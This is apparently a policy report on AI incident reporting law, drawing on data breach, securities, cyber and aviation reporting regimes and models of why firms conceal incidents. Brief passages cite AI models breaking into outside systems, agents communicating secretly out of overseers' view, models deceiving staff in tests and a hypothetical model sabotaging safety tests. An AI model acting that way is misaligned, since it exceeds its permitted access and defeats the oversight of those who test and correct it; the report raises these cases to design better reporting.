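The second change matters far more. Suppose a clinic emails a spreadsheet of 40 patients to the wrong supplier, which promises to delete it. At present the clinic has to report this unless it can conclude that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal it would have to report only if it concluded that a high risk was likely. The many breaches that fall between those two conclusions would no longer need a report, and the default in cases of doubt would change from reporting to not reporting.

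By comparison, the extra day looks minor. Hickman, a lawyer quoted in an article by White & Case (2026), welcomed it but expected it to make very little difference to most companies, because a first report will lack detail whether it comes on day three or day four. This is also an argument for keeping the 72-hour deadline.

The regulators support both changes. EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a statement issued with the EU's data protection supervisor, expects a much smaller burden on organisations without any loss of protection for individuals. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* adds that they back common templates and lists of circumstances that require notification, and Clifford Chance (2026) notes that they suggested similar changes to notification duties in other EU laws. Even the bodies that receive the reports want fewer of them. They also want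 to make "high risk" more like a rule by listing examples, which they can do because they have already seen many cases.

The EDPB is already standardising the reports, without waiting for the new law. In 2026 it adopted a common notification template with predefined options and consulted on it until 5 August.

The law is still some way off. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position includes the 96-hour deadline and would also change which breaches companies must notify, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has a position, which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) expects in February 2027. Until the law changes, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold for notification still apply.

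### The SEC's four business days

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a different combination of fixed deadline and flexible standard in July 2023. It gave listed companies four business days to disclose a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form they use to announce important events to investors. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days start when the company itself decides that the incident is material, and it must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

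The fixed period therefore starts only when the company decides that an intrusion is material, and the time allowed for that decision is flexible. If a company discovers an intrusion on 1 June and decides on 22 June that it is material, it has until 26 June to file. An investor who thinks that is too long has to show that the three weeks before the decision were unreasonable, since the rule allows the four days after it. The SEC chose this test because a company often can't judge how important an intrusion is on the day it discovers it. The SEC also told companies not to delay the decision, for example by postponing a board committee's meeting past the normal time.

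Two early filings concerned the same Russian hacking group. Microsoft detected the group in its email system on 12 January 2024 and filed a week later, on 19 January. Hewlett Packard Enterprise learned of a similar intrusion on 12 December 2023 and filed six weeks later, on 24 January. Both companies filed under Item 1.05 and stated that the incident had not had a material impact on their operations. If neither had found its incident material, the four-day clock had not started and neither filing was late.

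Several other companies used Item 1.05 for incidents that they described as immaterial or hadn't finished assessing. On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC division that oversees company filings, encouraged companies to announce such incidents instead under Item 8.01, which covers voluntary disclosures. He said investors might otherwise think that every incident under Item 1.05 was material, but stressed that he didn't want to discourage voluntary disclosure. Companies then moved many of these announcements to Item 8.01.

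The early filings are another case of over-reporting under a vague threshold. Without changing the rule, the SEC's staff encouraged companies to report doubtful cases under Item 8.01, so that a filing under Item 1.05 would again indicate a material incident. The drawback is that Item 8.01 has no deadline. A company can announce an intrusion there, gain credit for openness and take longer to make the finding of materiality that starts the Item 1.05 deadline.

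In May 2025 five banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. They argued that it forces companies to disclose an attack publicly before they have contained it, that it conflicts with confidential reporting to other agencies, and that criminals use it to pressure victims. The last complaint has some basis. In November 2023, before the rule applied, a ransomware gang reported one of its victims to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack. Most of these objections are to public disclosure and have much less force against a confidential report to a regulator.

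### The newer fixed clocks

Lawmakers who have written cyber reporting duties since 2022 have mostly chosen hours instead of days, and several require more than one report.

| Duty | Recipient | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Patients and the US health department | Discovery, including what reasonable diligence would have revealed | At most 60 days; small breaches go to the department yearly | No fixed dates |
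| GDPR, Article 33 | Data protection authority | Awareness | 72 hours, where feasible | In phases, with no fixed dates |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Investors | The company's finding that the incident is material | Four business days | Amendment within four business days once missing information is available |
| NIS2 (EU) | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours from awareness, then a final report within a month |
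| DORA (EU) | Financial supervisor | Classification as major, and awareness | Four hours from classification, within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first report, then a final report within a month |
| CIRCIA (US) | Federal cybersecurity agency | Reasonable belief, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a payment | Updates when substantial new information appears |
| CERT-In (India) | CERT-In | Noticing the incident or hearing of it | Six hours | No fixed dates |

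NIS2, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, counts an incident as significant if it has caused severe disruption or "is capable of causing" it. A power company therefore can't wait to see whether an intruder in its control system does any damage before reporting it. The company must send a first warning within 24 hours, but it has to say little more than whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected.

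DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, addresses a problem the SEC left open, which is that a company can delay its deadline by being slow to assess an incident. A bank must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, so a slow classification doesn't normally give it more time. Some flexibility remains, because a bank that recognises only later that an incident was major gets four hours from that point. Even so, a drafter could copy this combination of limits wherever a clock depends on a company's own finding.

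CERT-In's directions of April 2022 come closest to a pure rule. They list twenty kinds of incident, including attacks on AI systems, and require all of them to be reported within six hours. The list was too broad to apply as written, since it includes targeted probing of critical networks, which large organisations experience all the time. Within weeks, CERT-In published an FAQ that limited the six-hour deadline to incidents that are severe, large in scale or dangerous to people, all criteria that require judgment.

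In the US, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. The statute set deadlines of 72 hours for reporting incidents and 24 hours for reporting ransom payments, but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which organisations and incidents it covers. CISA proposed definitions in April 2024 but missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finish them. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security added to the delay. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the final text went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to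 CISA.

This history supports what Kaplow's model suggested, that a deadline is easier to set than a threshold. Congress could write "72 hours" in a single sentence, but more than four years later there is still no binding definition of the event that starts the clock. Many comments on CISA's proposal asked for a narrower scope, less work and a better fit with other federal duties.

### One incident, several clocks

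In a September 2023 report to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies, with different definitions, deadlines and forms. It recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, a common form and a model deadline of 72 hours after an organization reasonably believes such an incident has occurred, with shorter deadlines for incidents that threaten essential services.

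The duplication persists. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's account of a recent panel run by Congress's audit office, says utilities can have to report the same incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into making the final rule fit existing duties.

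Suppose CIRCIA is in force and a listed US hospital group with patients in the EU confirms at noon on Monday 1 June 2026 that an intruder has copied its records. On 8 June the group decides that the incident is material, and at noon on 10 June it pays a ransom.

- Thursday 4 June, noon: the reports to an EU data protection authority and to CISA are due.
- Thursday 11 June, noon: CISA must hear about the ransom.
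- Friday 12 June: the filing for investors is due.
- Friday 31 July: the 60 days for telling patients and the health department run out.

The group may be able to manage five filings in two months, but it will find it harder to decide separately whether the event is a risk to individuals, a substantial cyber incident, a material event for investors and a breach of health data. Those decisions need four kinds of advice, and most of them fall in the days when the same staff are trying to get the intruder out. The deadlines themselves are easy to align, and American lawmakers seem to be doing so already. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) describes coming rules that will also set a 72-hour deadline, up from eight hours in an earlier draft.

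The EU is trying to reduce the number of places where a company has to file. The Commission proposed a single EU entry point for incident reports, but the member states want one in each country, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the member states would supplement the national portals with an EU-level information point. A company operating in ten countries would gain less from this than from the Commission's plan, and both plans leave the different thresholds in place.

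### What carries over to AI

A data breach is a fairly well-defined event in which somebody gains access to personal data without permission. Engineers can usually establish this from access logs, and the company has a database of the people affected, so it can count them and write to them. These facts make "72 hours from awareness" a workable rule because they give the company something definite to be aware of.

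Some AI incidents have the same features. If a model enters another company's system or somebody copies its weights, the logs can show the event and its date, and a 72-hour limit should work about as well as it does under the GDPR. But logs alone don't settle whether the deception category in California's law applies. A short deadline for that category would start when the developer reaches a conclusion, much as the SEC's starts with a finding of materiality, and would need a DORA-style limit that runs from when the developer first becomes aware of the underlying behaviour.

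The absence of known victims changes which deadlines are relevant. The state limits of 30 to 60 days, and HIPAA's 60, allow time to identify people and send them letters. An AI developer that reports to an agency doesn't have to do either, so its deadline is better compared with those for notifying an authority. Those cluster around 72 hours, which makes California's 15 days look long. Victims also help enforce breach laws, because customers may find their data for sale or see fraud on their accounts, but they would see no such signs of a failure inside a laboratory.

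Over-notification may be less of a problem for AI than it has been under these regimes. European data authorities receive about 160,000 notifications a year because almost every organisation holds personal data. Only a small number of companies train frontier models, and even if each filed a doubtful report every week, a small agency could read them all. But Article 73 of the EU AI Act will cover providers of high-risk systems across many industries, so national authorities could face the same problem as under the GDPR. They would also lack the years of similar cases that let the data authorities say which reports they no longer need.

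AI reporting duties will also add to the overlapping deadlines. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to assess the breach under cyber and data protection law, while OpenAI had to consider laws about AI. Hugging Face could see which systems the models had reached, and OpenAI could see what the models had been doing. Under present laws, the two companies would report this information to different authorities on different dates, in forms that were not designed to be read together.

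## Why firms do not report, and what the design can change

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep the whole event quiet. When a model misbehaves inside its developer's own systems, the developer may be the only one who knows. Compliance with a reporting law then depends on whether the developer thinks it is better off reporting.

### The decision to report

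Suppose a company discovers an event that the law requires it to report. Reporting costs it an amount C, made up of legal liability, bad publicity and attention from regulators. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the event with probability p, and the company then bears C anyway. With probability q, a regulator or court also decides that the silence broke the law and imposes a fine, F. A company that weighs only these costs reports when

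C < p(C + qF)

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C / (C + qF).

If C is $20 million, an invented figure, and F is $1 million, California's maximum per violation, the company reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20/21, or about 95%. That is the threshold even when silence is certain to count as a breach (q = 1).

A vague duty lowers q, because the company can argue that the event wasn't "serious" or the delay wasn't "undue". How much this matters depends on the fine. The table compares California's maximum fine with the EU AI Act's maximum for general-purpose models, which is 3% of turnover, or $300 million for a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion.

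| Chance that silence counts as a breach (q) | Discovery must be at least this likely: $1 million fine | Discovery must be at least this likely: $300 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 6% |
| 50% | 98% | 12% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 40% |

The choice between a rule and a standard affects incentives much more under the EU's penalties than under California's. Vague wording makes almost no difference when the fine is $1 million, because even a fine that is certain to be imposed is small beside the other costs. A $300 million fine is large enough that vague wording can change whether the company reports.

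Whistleblowers and audits raise p, the chance of discovery. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies are ever discovered. There is no such figure for AI incidents, but if p were also a third, silence would cost the company in the example an average of $7 million, while reporting would cost $20 million. Doubling p to two thirds would raise the average cost of silence to $14 million, still less than the cost of reporting. For reporting to be cheaper, the fine would have to exceed $40 million if p were one third, or $10 million if p were two thirds.

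A capped fine also has the least effect on the worst incidents. If reporting costs the company $1 million, a $1 million fine is enough to make reporting worthwhile once discovery is more than 50% likely. If reporting costs $200 million, discovery has to be 99.5% likely for the same fine to be enough. Severe incidents are harder to hide, but a model secretly sabotaging its developer's safety tests could be a very serious incident that is invisible from outside.

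The formula leaves out some reasons to report. A failed cover-up may cost more than an early admission. If it cost twice as much in this example, the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile would fall from 95% to 49%. Some managers also want to obey the law. But the formula fits the over-reporting of data breaches in Europe, where reporting is cheap and the maximum fines are high, so even a small chance of discovery is enough to make reporting worthwhile.

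### Cyber-attacks that companies hid

Nobody can count the attacks that companies have hidden successfully, but some hidden attacks come out later. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares these with attacks that companies announced themselves. It uses two databases to identify 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. The companies disclosed 143 of them. In another 47 cases, an outsider discovered an attack that the company had known about for at least two days and had not disclosed. Outsiders also discovered the other 86, but the companies described those as immaterial or didn't respond.

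In the month after investors learned of an attack, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% if the company had disclosed it and 3.56% if the company had withheld it. The researchers conclude that companies hide the more severe attacks, which is consistent with the formula. However, part of the larger fall could be investors punishing the concealment itself. A severity index based on the type and amount of stolen data avoids that problem. Withheld attacks also scored higher on this index, but the difference was small (4.9 against 4.3 on a ten-point scale) and only weakly significant.

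Amir and colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. Suspicious investors have already marked the shares down, so silence does less to protect the price. The estimate assumes that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss that managers are willing to disclose, which makes that largest loss twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing it by 3.56%, the average loss from a withheld attack, implies that managers would disclose once investors see about a 40% chance that the company is hiding an attack. The figure is rough, because it also assumes that the withheld attacks that later became public resemble those that never did. It measures investors' suspicion, not the chance of discovery in the formula.

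On average, 14 financial analysts followed the companies that disclosed an attack, compared with ten for those that withheld one. The companies that withheld attacks had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Both differences are consistent with companies disclosing when they expect somebody to find out, though companies with more analysts also tend to be larger.

The same researchers later studied insider trading around 192 attacks and summarised the results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Top officers tended to sell shares before outsiders found out about attacks their company had withheld. The researchers found no significant selling before attacks that companies disclosed. Managers were less likely to withhold an attack and trade on the information if their company was incorporated in a state that required notice to the attorney general. The researchers contrast this clear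 requirement with disclosure rules that leave more to managers' discretion.

This is unusually direct evidence for rules, but only 33 of the 192 attacks were withheld. The stricter states, unlike the others, also had an official who receives the reports, and Kesari's results on identity theft suggest that who receives them has an effect of its own.

### Uber's hidden breach

In October 2016, hackers found log-in keys in Uber's code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used the keys to download more than 25 million names and email addresses and 600,000 driver's licence numbers, according to the FTC (2018), the US consumer protection agency. The agency was already investigating Uber over a similar 2014 breach.

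The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) describes what happened next. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data, and the new breach had exposed unencrypted data. Sullivan's team tracked down the hackers, paid them $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the hack as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Sullivan falsely told other employees that Uber's general counsel knew about this.

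According to the FTC, Uber learned of the breach on 14 November 2016 and told consumers on 21 November 2017. By then it had a new chief executive, whom Sullivan had misled about the breach. The law firm Mintz (2018) says an outside audit exposed the breach, carried out by another law firm that Uber's board had hired to investigate the former security team. This was about a year after Uber learned of the breach.

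Sullivan had an unusually strong personal reason not to report the breach. News of it would have undermined his own testimony, while any fine for silence would have fallen mainly on Uber. Fining the company may do little to change such a decision. Fining managers has a weakness too, because companies can offset the fines by insuring managers or changing their pay, as Admati and colleagues show.

Criminal liability is harder to offset. *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (Dissent, 2025) reports that a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and that a judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, and in March 2026 Sullivan asked the US Supreme Court to review it. But the obstruction charge required an investigation that was already open, and the concealment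 charge required a felony by the hackers. If an AI executive hides misbehaviour by the company's own model, there may be no open investigation and no underlying felony.

### Lower sanctions for companies that report

A legislature can also lower the sanction for those who report. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to do this without weakening deterrence. In its model, an authority examines people with probability p and makes those who have caused harm pay a sanction, s. Anyone who reports causing harm pays a different sanction, r, and is not examined. A person who weighs only these costs reports if r is no greater than p times s.

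If the authority sets r equal to ps, people deciding whether to do something harmful expect to pay the same as before. For example, if a company that doesn't report has a 20% chance of a $10 million fine, a company that reports should pay $2 million. The authority saves money because it doesn't need to examine companies that have reported. If it examines 20% of 1,000 companies at $50,000 each, it spends $10 million. If 100 of them report, it examines 20% of the other 900, which costs $9 million. Companies that dislike risk also gain, because they exchange an uncertain large fine for a certain small one.

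The discount encourages reporting only if companies that stay silent might be caught. If nobody checks, the expected sanction for not reporting (ps) is zero, so companies have no reason to accept any sanction for reporting. In the model, the authority also chooses what reporting costs, but much of an AI developer's cost comes from customers, investors and people who sue. A legislature that waives its own fines therefore removes only part of the cost, because it can't stop customers leaving.

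Recent US policy goes further than Kaplow and Shavell's discount. In May 2025, a senior Justice Department official announced that companies would face no charges if they reported their own misconduct, cooperated fully and repaired the damage. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan later offered to waive fines as well, provided that the company makes reasonable efforts to compensate victims. Their offer applies even if senior leaders took part in the misconduct or whistleblowers had already exposed it.

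Admati and colleagues argue that such deep discounts can increase harm. In their model, shareholders choose a manager's pay contract to maximise profit after fines. A lower fine makes misconduct more profitable, so the contract can encourage the manager to commit more of it before the company reports. In an invented example, a developer can save $5 million by skipping a precaution, but would then face a one-in-three chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $10 million, so it takes the precaution. If reporting cancels the fine, the developer can skip the precaution, report what happens and keep the $5 million. If reporting only reduces the fine to $10 million, skipping the precaution still costs more than it saves.

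This objection is weaker for AI incidents that are accidents, since nobody plans to profit from them. It applies more to decisions such as running a dangerous test with cheap containment. A law could address this by protecting the act of reporting while still penalizing the carelessness that led to the incident, but the company would then have more to fear from reporting.

### Companies that avoid looking

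A company can't report incidents it doesn't know about, and liability may give it a reason not to look for them. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) studied strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' wrongs however careful it was. Monitoring saves the company money by deterring some wrongs, but it also helps the authorities detect the wrongs that still happen, which the company must then pay for.

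In their example, five employees commit a wrong if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each wrong. With monitoring, only three employees commit a wrong, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. If the company pays a fine of F for each detected wrong, it expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring. With monitoring, it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of the monitoring. The company therefore does better by not monitoring, even though monitoring would prevent two wrongs, and raising the fine makes the difference larger.

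An AI developer can face the same incentive. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own test records, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to report. Under California's law, the deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that doesn't know about an incident has no deadline to meet. A heavier fine for failing to report could make developers less willing to search, because they would risk a larger penalty if they found an incident and then handled it badly.

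Arlen and Kraakman would make liability depend partly on whether the company monitors, investigates and reports. If a company that did all this properly paid nothing for the remaining wrongs, monitoring could no longer increase its bill, but the company would escape part of the social cost of its business and might do too much of it. They therefore favour a mixed system, with high penalties that drop if the company fulfils these duties. A company that fulfils them all would still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection, so a $10 million harm that the authorities detect half the time would cost it $20 million.

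If the law requires proper monitoring, somebody has to decide what that means. Arlen and Kraakman warn that uncertainty about the duty can lead companies to monitor too little or too much, but they think even a badly specified duty is usually better than none. For AI developers, a legislature could start with a few fixed requirements, such as keeping logs of what AI agents do and reviewing every unexpected connection to an outside system. An inspector could check compliance with these without judging whether a developer's whole safety programme was adequate.

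### How companies get round each form

A fixed threshold usually depends on something a company can influence, even though it can't change the number of people an incident killed. The company can divide one failure into several incidents, delay the inquiry that would reveal an injury, or relabel the event. Uber used its agreement to try to relabel unauthorised access, which is a crime, as authorised research. The Ninth Circuit ruled that permission granted after the hack could not make the access lawful.

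Parts of California's AI law are open to the same tactic. A developer could decide afterwards that an employee who copied model weights had permission, or that a test in which a model deceived staff was designed to elicit deception. A drafter could make this harder by requiring developers to record in advance who has access to the weights and what each test is for.

Under a standard, a company is more likely to rely on an expert opinion that nothing serious happened. Suppose that reporting again costs $20 million, the fine is $300 million, and there is a 10% chance of discovery and an 80% chance that a court would then treat silence as a breach. The expected cost of silence is $26 million, so the company reports. Now suppose its lawyers write a careful opinion that the event was not "serious", which lowers the chance of a breach finding to 30%. The expected cost of silence falls to $11 million,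 and the company doesn't report. The opinion only has to be reasonable enough to persuade a court that the company acted in good faith, so it can have this effect even if it is wrong, and without any dishonesty.

Companies can defeat the law by relabelling an incident or by claiming it was not serious, but relabelling is easier to expose. Inspectors can use a log or a witness to contradict a false statement about who had permission or when a test began, whereas an opinion about seriousness is hard to prove false. Regulators can make such opinions less useful as an excuse by publishing examples of serious events. They could also require companies to keep a written record of each decision not to report, as the GDPR does for data breaches, so that inspectors can compare the decisions with the facts.

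### What the remedies change

The usual remedies either protect companies that report or make silence riskier. To compare them, we can divide the $20 million cost of reporting into $8 million from bad publicity, $7 million from lawsuits and $5 million in penalties for the incident itself. These figures are invented too. The table shows how large the fine for silence must be before reporting becomes cheaper, assuming silence is certain to count as a breach. Confidentiality helps only if the event doesn't come out some other way, and we assume the same of a rule against using the report in lawsuits.

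| Protection for companies that report | Fine needed if discovery is one-third likely | Fine needed if discovery is two-thirds likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $10 million |
| Confidential reports | $24 million | $6 million |
| Confidential reports that nobody can use in lawsuits | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Penalties for the incident waived | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| All of these protections | No fine needed | No fine needed |

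Waiving $5 million of penalties encourages reporting about as much as preventing $8 million of bad publicity when discovery is unlikely. It has a larger effect when discovery is likely, because the waiver still applies if the event comes out later. California's $1 million maximum fine is too low in every row of the table that requires a fine. The FRONTIER bill would count each day of silence separately, so 40 days could bring the fine to $40 million.

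Confidentiality is the easiest protection to grant, and California already grants it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. Developers are therefore probably less afraid to report in California than in Illinois, where reports also go to the attorney general.

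Environmental law has a longer history of barring the use of reports in litigation. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states gave companies some form of privilege for their own environmental audits, and some also waived penalties for violations that a company found, disclosed and corrected. Arlen and Kraakman thought the privileges failed to create the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. A narrower version would bar claimants from using the report itself but let them prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses, so a company couldn't make damaging evidence unusable by copying it into a report.

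Whistleblower protection makes it more likely that an unreported incident will be discovered. SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities about an unreported incident if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law by not reporting it. LawAI points out that this also gives developers a reason to tell their staff when they have filed a report, so that nobody goes to the attorney general unnecessarily.

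The whistleblower protection has large gaps, however. It doesn't cover outside evaluation firms or contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, a negligible sum for most large developers, though the employee can also sue for damages.

The wording of the reporting threshold also affects whistleblowers. An employee can easily tell that the company should have reported a death, but may hesitate over whether an event "materially increased" catastrophic risk. But open wording also gives the employee more room to argue that they reasonably believed the company had to report the event. If a fixed threshold clearly excludes an event, such as a break-in that injured nobody, the company has no duty to report it, and an employee who discloses it needs another legal ground for protection.

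People other than employees may also notice incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers reported others. A reporting channel for customers and affected companies would likewise add reports of AI incidents that employees had not reported. It would help most with harm outside the developer, and very little with deception during an internal test.

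### Whether protection weakens accountability

If the law protects companies that report incidents, people harmed by an AI system may lose evidence, the public may never hear what happened, and a careless developer may escape punishment by admitting its carelessness to an agency that keeps the admission secret. Legislators who wrote the law to hold companies accountable could reasonably think these protections defeat its purpose.

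Supporters of protection reply that, without it, companies would often not write a report at all. A claimant loses nothing by being unable to use a report that would not otherwise exist, and the regulator learns about a danger. This reply is convincing for incidents that only the developer could know about, such as near misses and internal failures. It is much weaker for incidents that outsiders would have discovered anyway, such as those with visible victims, because protection then reduces accountability and adds little information.

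Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power, rail and medicine. They found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. They therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for learning and another that lets citizens trigger an audit. Someone would still have to decide which incidents belong in which system, and a developer will prefer the more lenient one if given the choice.

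India deliberately chose to separate reporting from penalties, according to Schwab and colleagues. This makes vague wording less of a problem, because a company that faces no fine for misjudging the threshold doesn't need to buy an opinion in its defence. But removing the fine for silence also removes a reason to report. When F is zero in the formula, the company reports only if C is less than pC. That is impossible, so the company will report only if reporting brings some advantage that silence does not.

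That advantage could be immunity from penalties that a company would still face if it stayed silent and the incident came out. India's approach therefore seems more likely to work if regulators keep the power to punish the underlying failure and give it up only for companies that report. US aviation regulators similarly waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own mistakes.

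## What aviation reporting shows

Aviation combines mandatory reporting of listed events with a voluntary system that protects people who admit mistakes. Both have run for decades, and investigators have compared the reports people filed near one airport with what automated systems recorded there.

### The mandatory US duty

In the US, an aircraft's operator must report every accident and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents. This rule, known as Part 830, appears in *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

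Under Part 830, an accident is an event between boarding and the last person leaving the aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The regulation defines each of these terms. Serious injuries include those that require more than 48 hours in hospital and most broken bones. A simple fracture of a finger is excluded, though it would count as an injury under California's AI law.

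The list of serious incidents includes:

- a fire in flight
- a failure of the flight controls
- the loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays
- an airliner landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway
- damage of more than $25,000 to property other than the aircraft.

Most of these can happen without anybody getting hurt, so the list covers some near misses without operators having to estimate how bad they could have been. The NTSB can also add to the list. In 2010, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, told operators of five additions in a notice titled *New Accident Reporting Requirement to the National Transportation Safety Board*.

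Some items still require judgment. Airliners carry a system that issues a command, called a resolution advisory, to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The operator has to report the advisory only if obeying it was necessary to avert "a substantial risk of collision".

Part 830 specifies in detail which events operators must report, but it sets no number of hours for the first notice, which is due "immediately" and by the fastest means available. The notice has to include only the basic facts available, such as the aircraft's position and the number of people killed. The operator must then file a written report within ten days of an accident. After a listed incident that was not an accident, the operator must file one only if the NTSB asks for it. Meanwhile, the operator must preserve the wreckage and all records.

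### Europe's two clocks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires individuals as well as companies to report. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and some airport staff must report events that may pose a significant risk and fall into categories such as near collisions, system malfunctions and maintenance problems. The regulation leaves the detailed list to the European Commission, which published it in a companion regulation in 2015, described in SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*.

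The individual has 72 hours from becoming aware of the event, unless exceptional circumstances prevent a report. The organisation then has 72 hours from its own awareness to tell the authority. Suppose a pilot narrowly avoids another aircraft at noon on 1 June, the airline learns of it only from the pilot, and everybody uses all the time allowed:

- 4 June, noon: the pilot reports to the airline.
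- 7 June, noon: the airline reports to the authority.
- 4 July: if the airline has identified a safety risk, it sends any preliminary analysis and the action it plans to take.
- 4 September: the final analysis is due, "in principle".

The authority may therefore wait six days for the first report, but it will also receive an analysis, which none of the three US state AI laws requires. If the airline's response looks inadequate, the authority must make sure the airline does more.

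Because individuals have a separate deadline, it also matters less whose knowledge counts as the company's. If a similar duty had covered AI agents that communicate in secret, the OpenAI staff who traced an alert to the agents' message board on 27 June would have had until 30 June to report it internally, whether or not their managers knew.

People who must report their own mistakes need some assurance about how they will be treated. The regulation relies on "just culture", meaning that nobody is punished for acts or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. A controller who misjudges the distance between two aircraft on a busy evening would normally be protected, while a mechanic who signs off a repair that was never done would not.

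Under this principle, employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and authorities may not use the reports against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. States must also not prosecute unintentional violations that they know about only from a report. National criminal law can override this last protection, and victims can still sue.

The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. So although the regulation relies on lists and deadlines, it uses a standard to decide who is protected. A pilot deciding how frank to be has to guess how an official will later classify the mistake.

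### NASA's voluntary system

In October 1974, an airline crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the agency's Aviation Safety Reporting System to this accident.

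Anyone involved in aviation can report a hazard or a mistake to the system. According to *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (FAA, 2021), the FAA chose NASA to receive the reports because this would guarantee anonymity and so bring in more information. NASA does not regulate airlines or pilots and cannot punish them.

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to the reporter and destroys the original report. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so the reporter has the only proof of filing.

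That proof can save a pilot from a penalty. If the FAA finds that somebody broke its rules, it will record the violation but impose no fine or suspension, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found another violation by that person in the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

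The FAA may not use the NASA report in enforcement, but it can act on what it learns from other sources, such as radar. Reporting therefore has very little downside for a pilot and offers protection if someone else noticed the mistake. The ten-day limit is also fixed, but a pilot who misses it loses only the waiver and does not break the law.

Confidentiality does not cover the most serious events. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, without removing the names.

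### How much people report

NASA received about 400 reports a month when the system began. It received 90,100 in 2014 and 107,879 in 2019. The yearly total fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, and recovered to 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026, NASA was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month.

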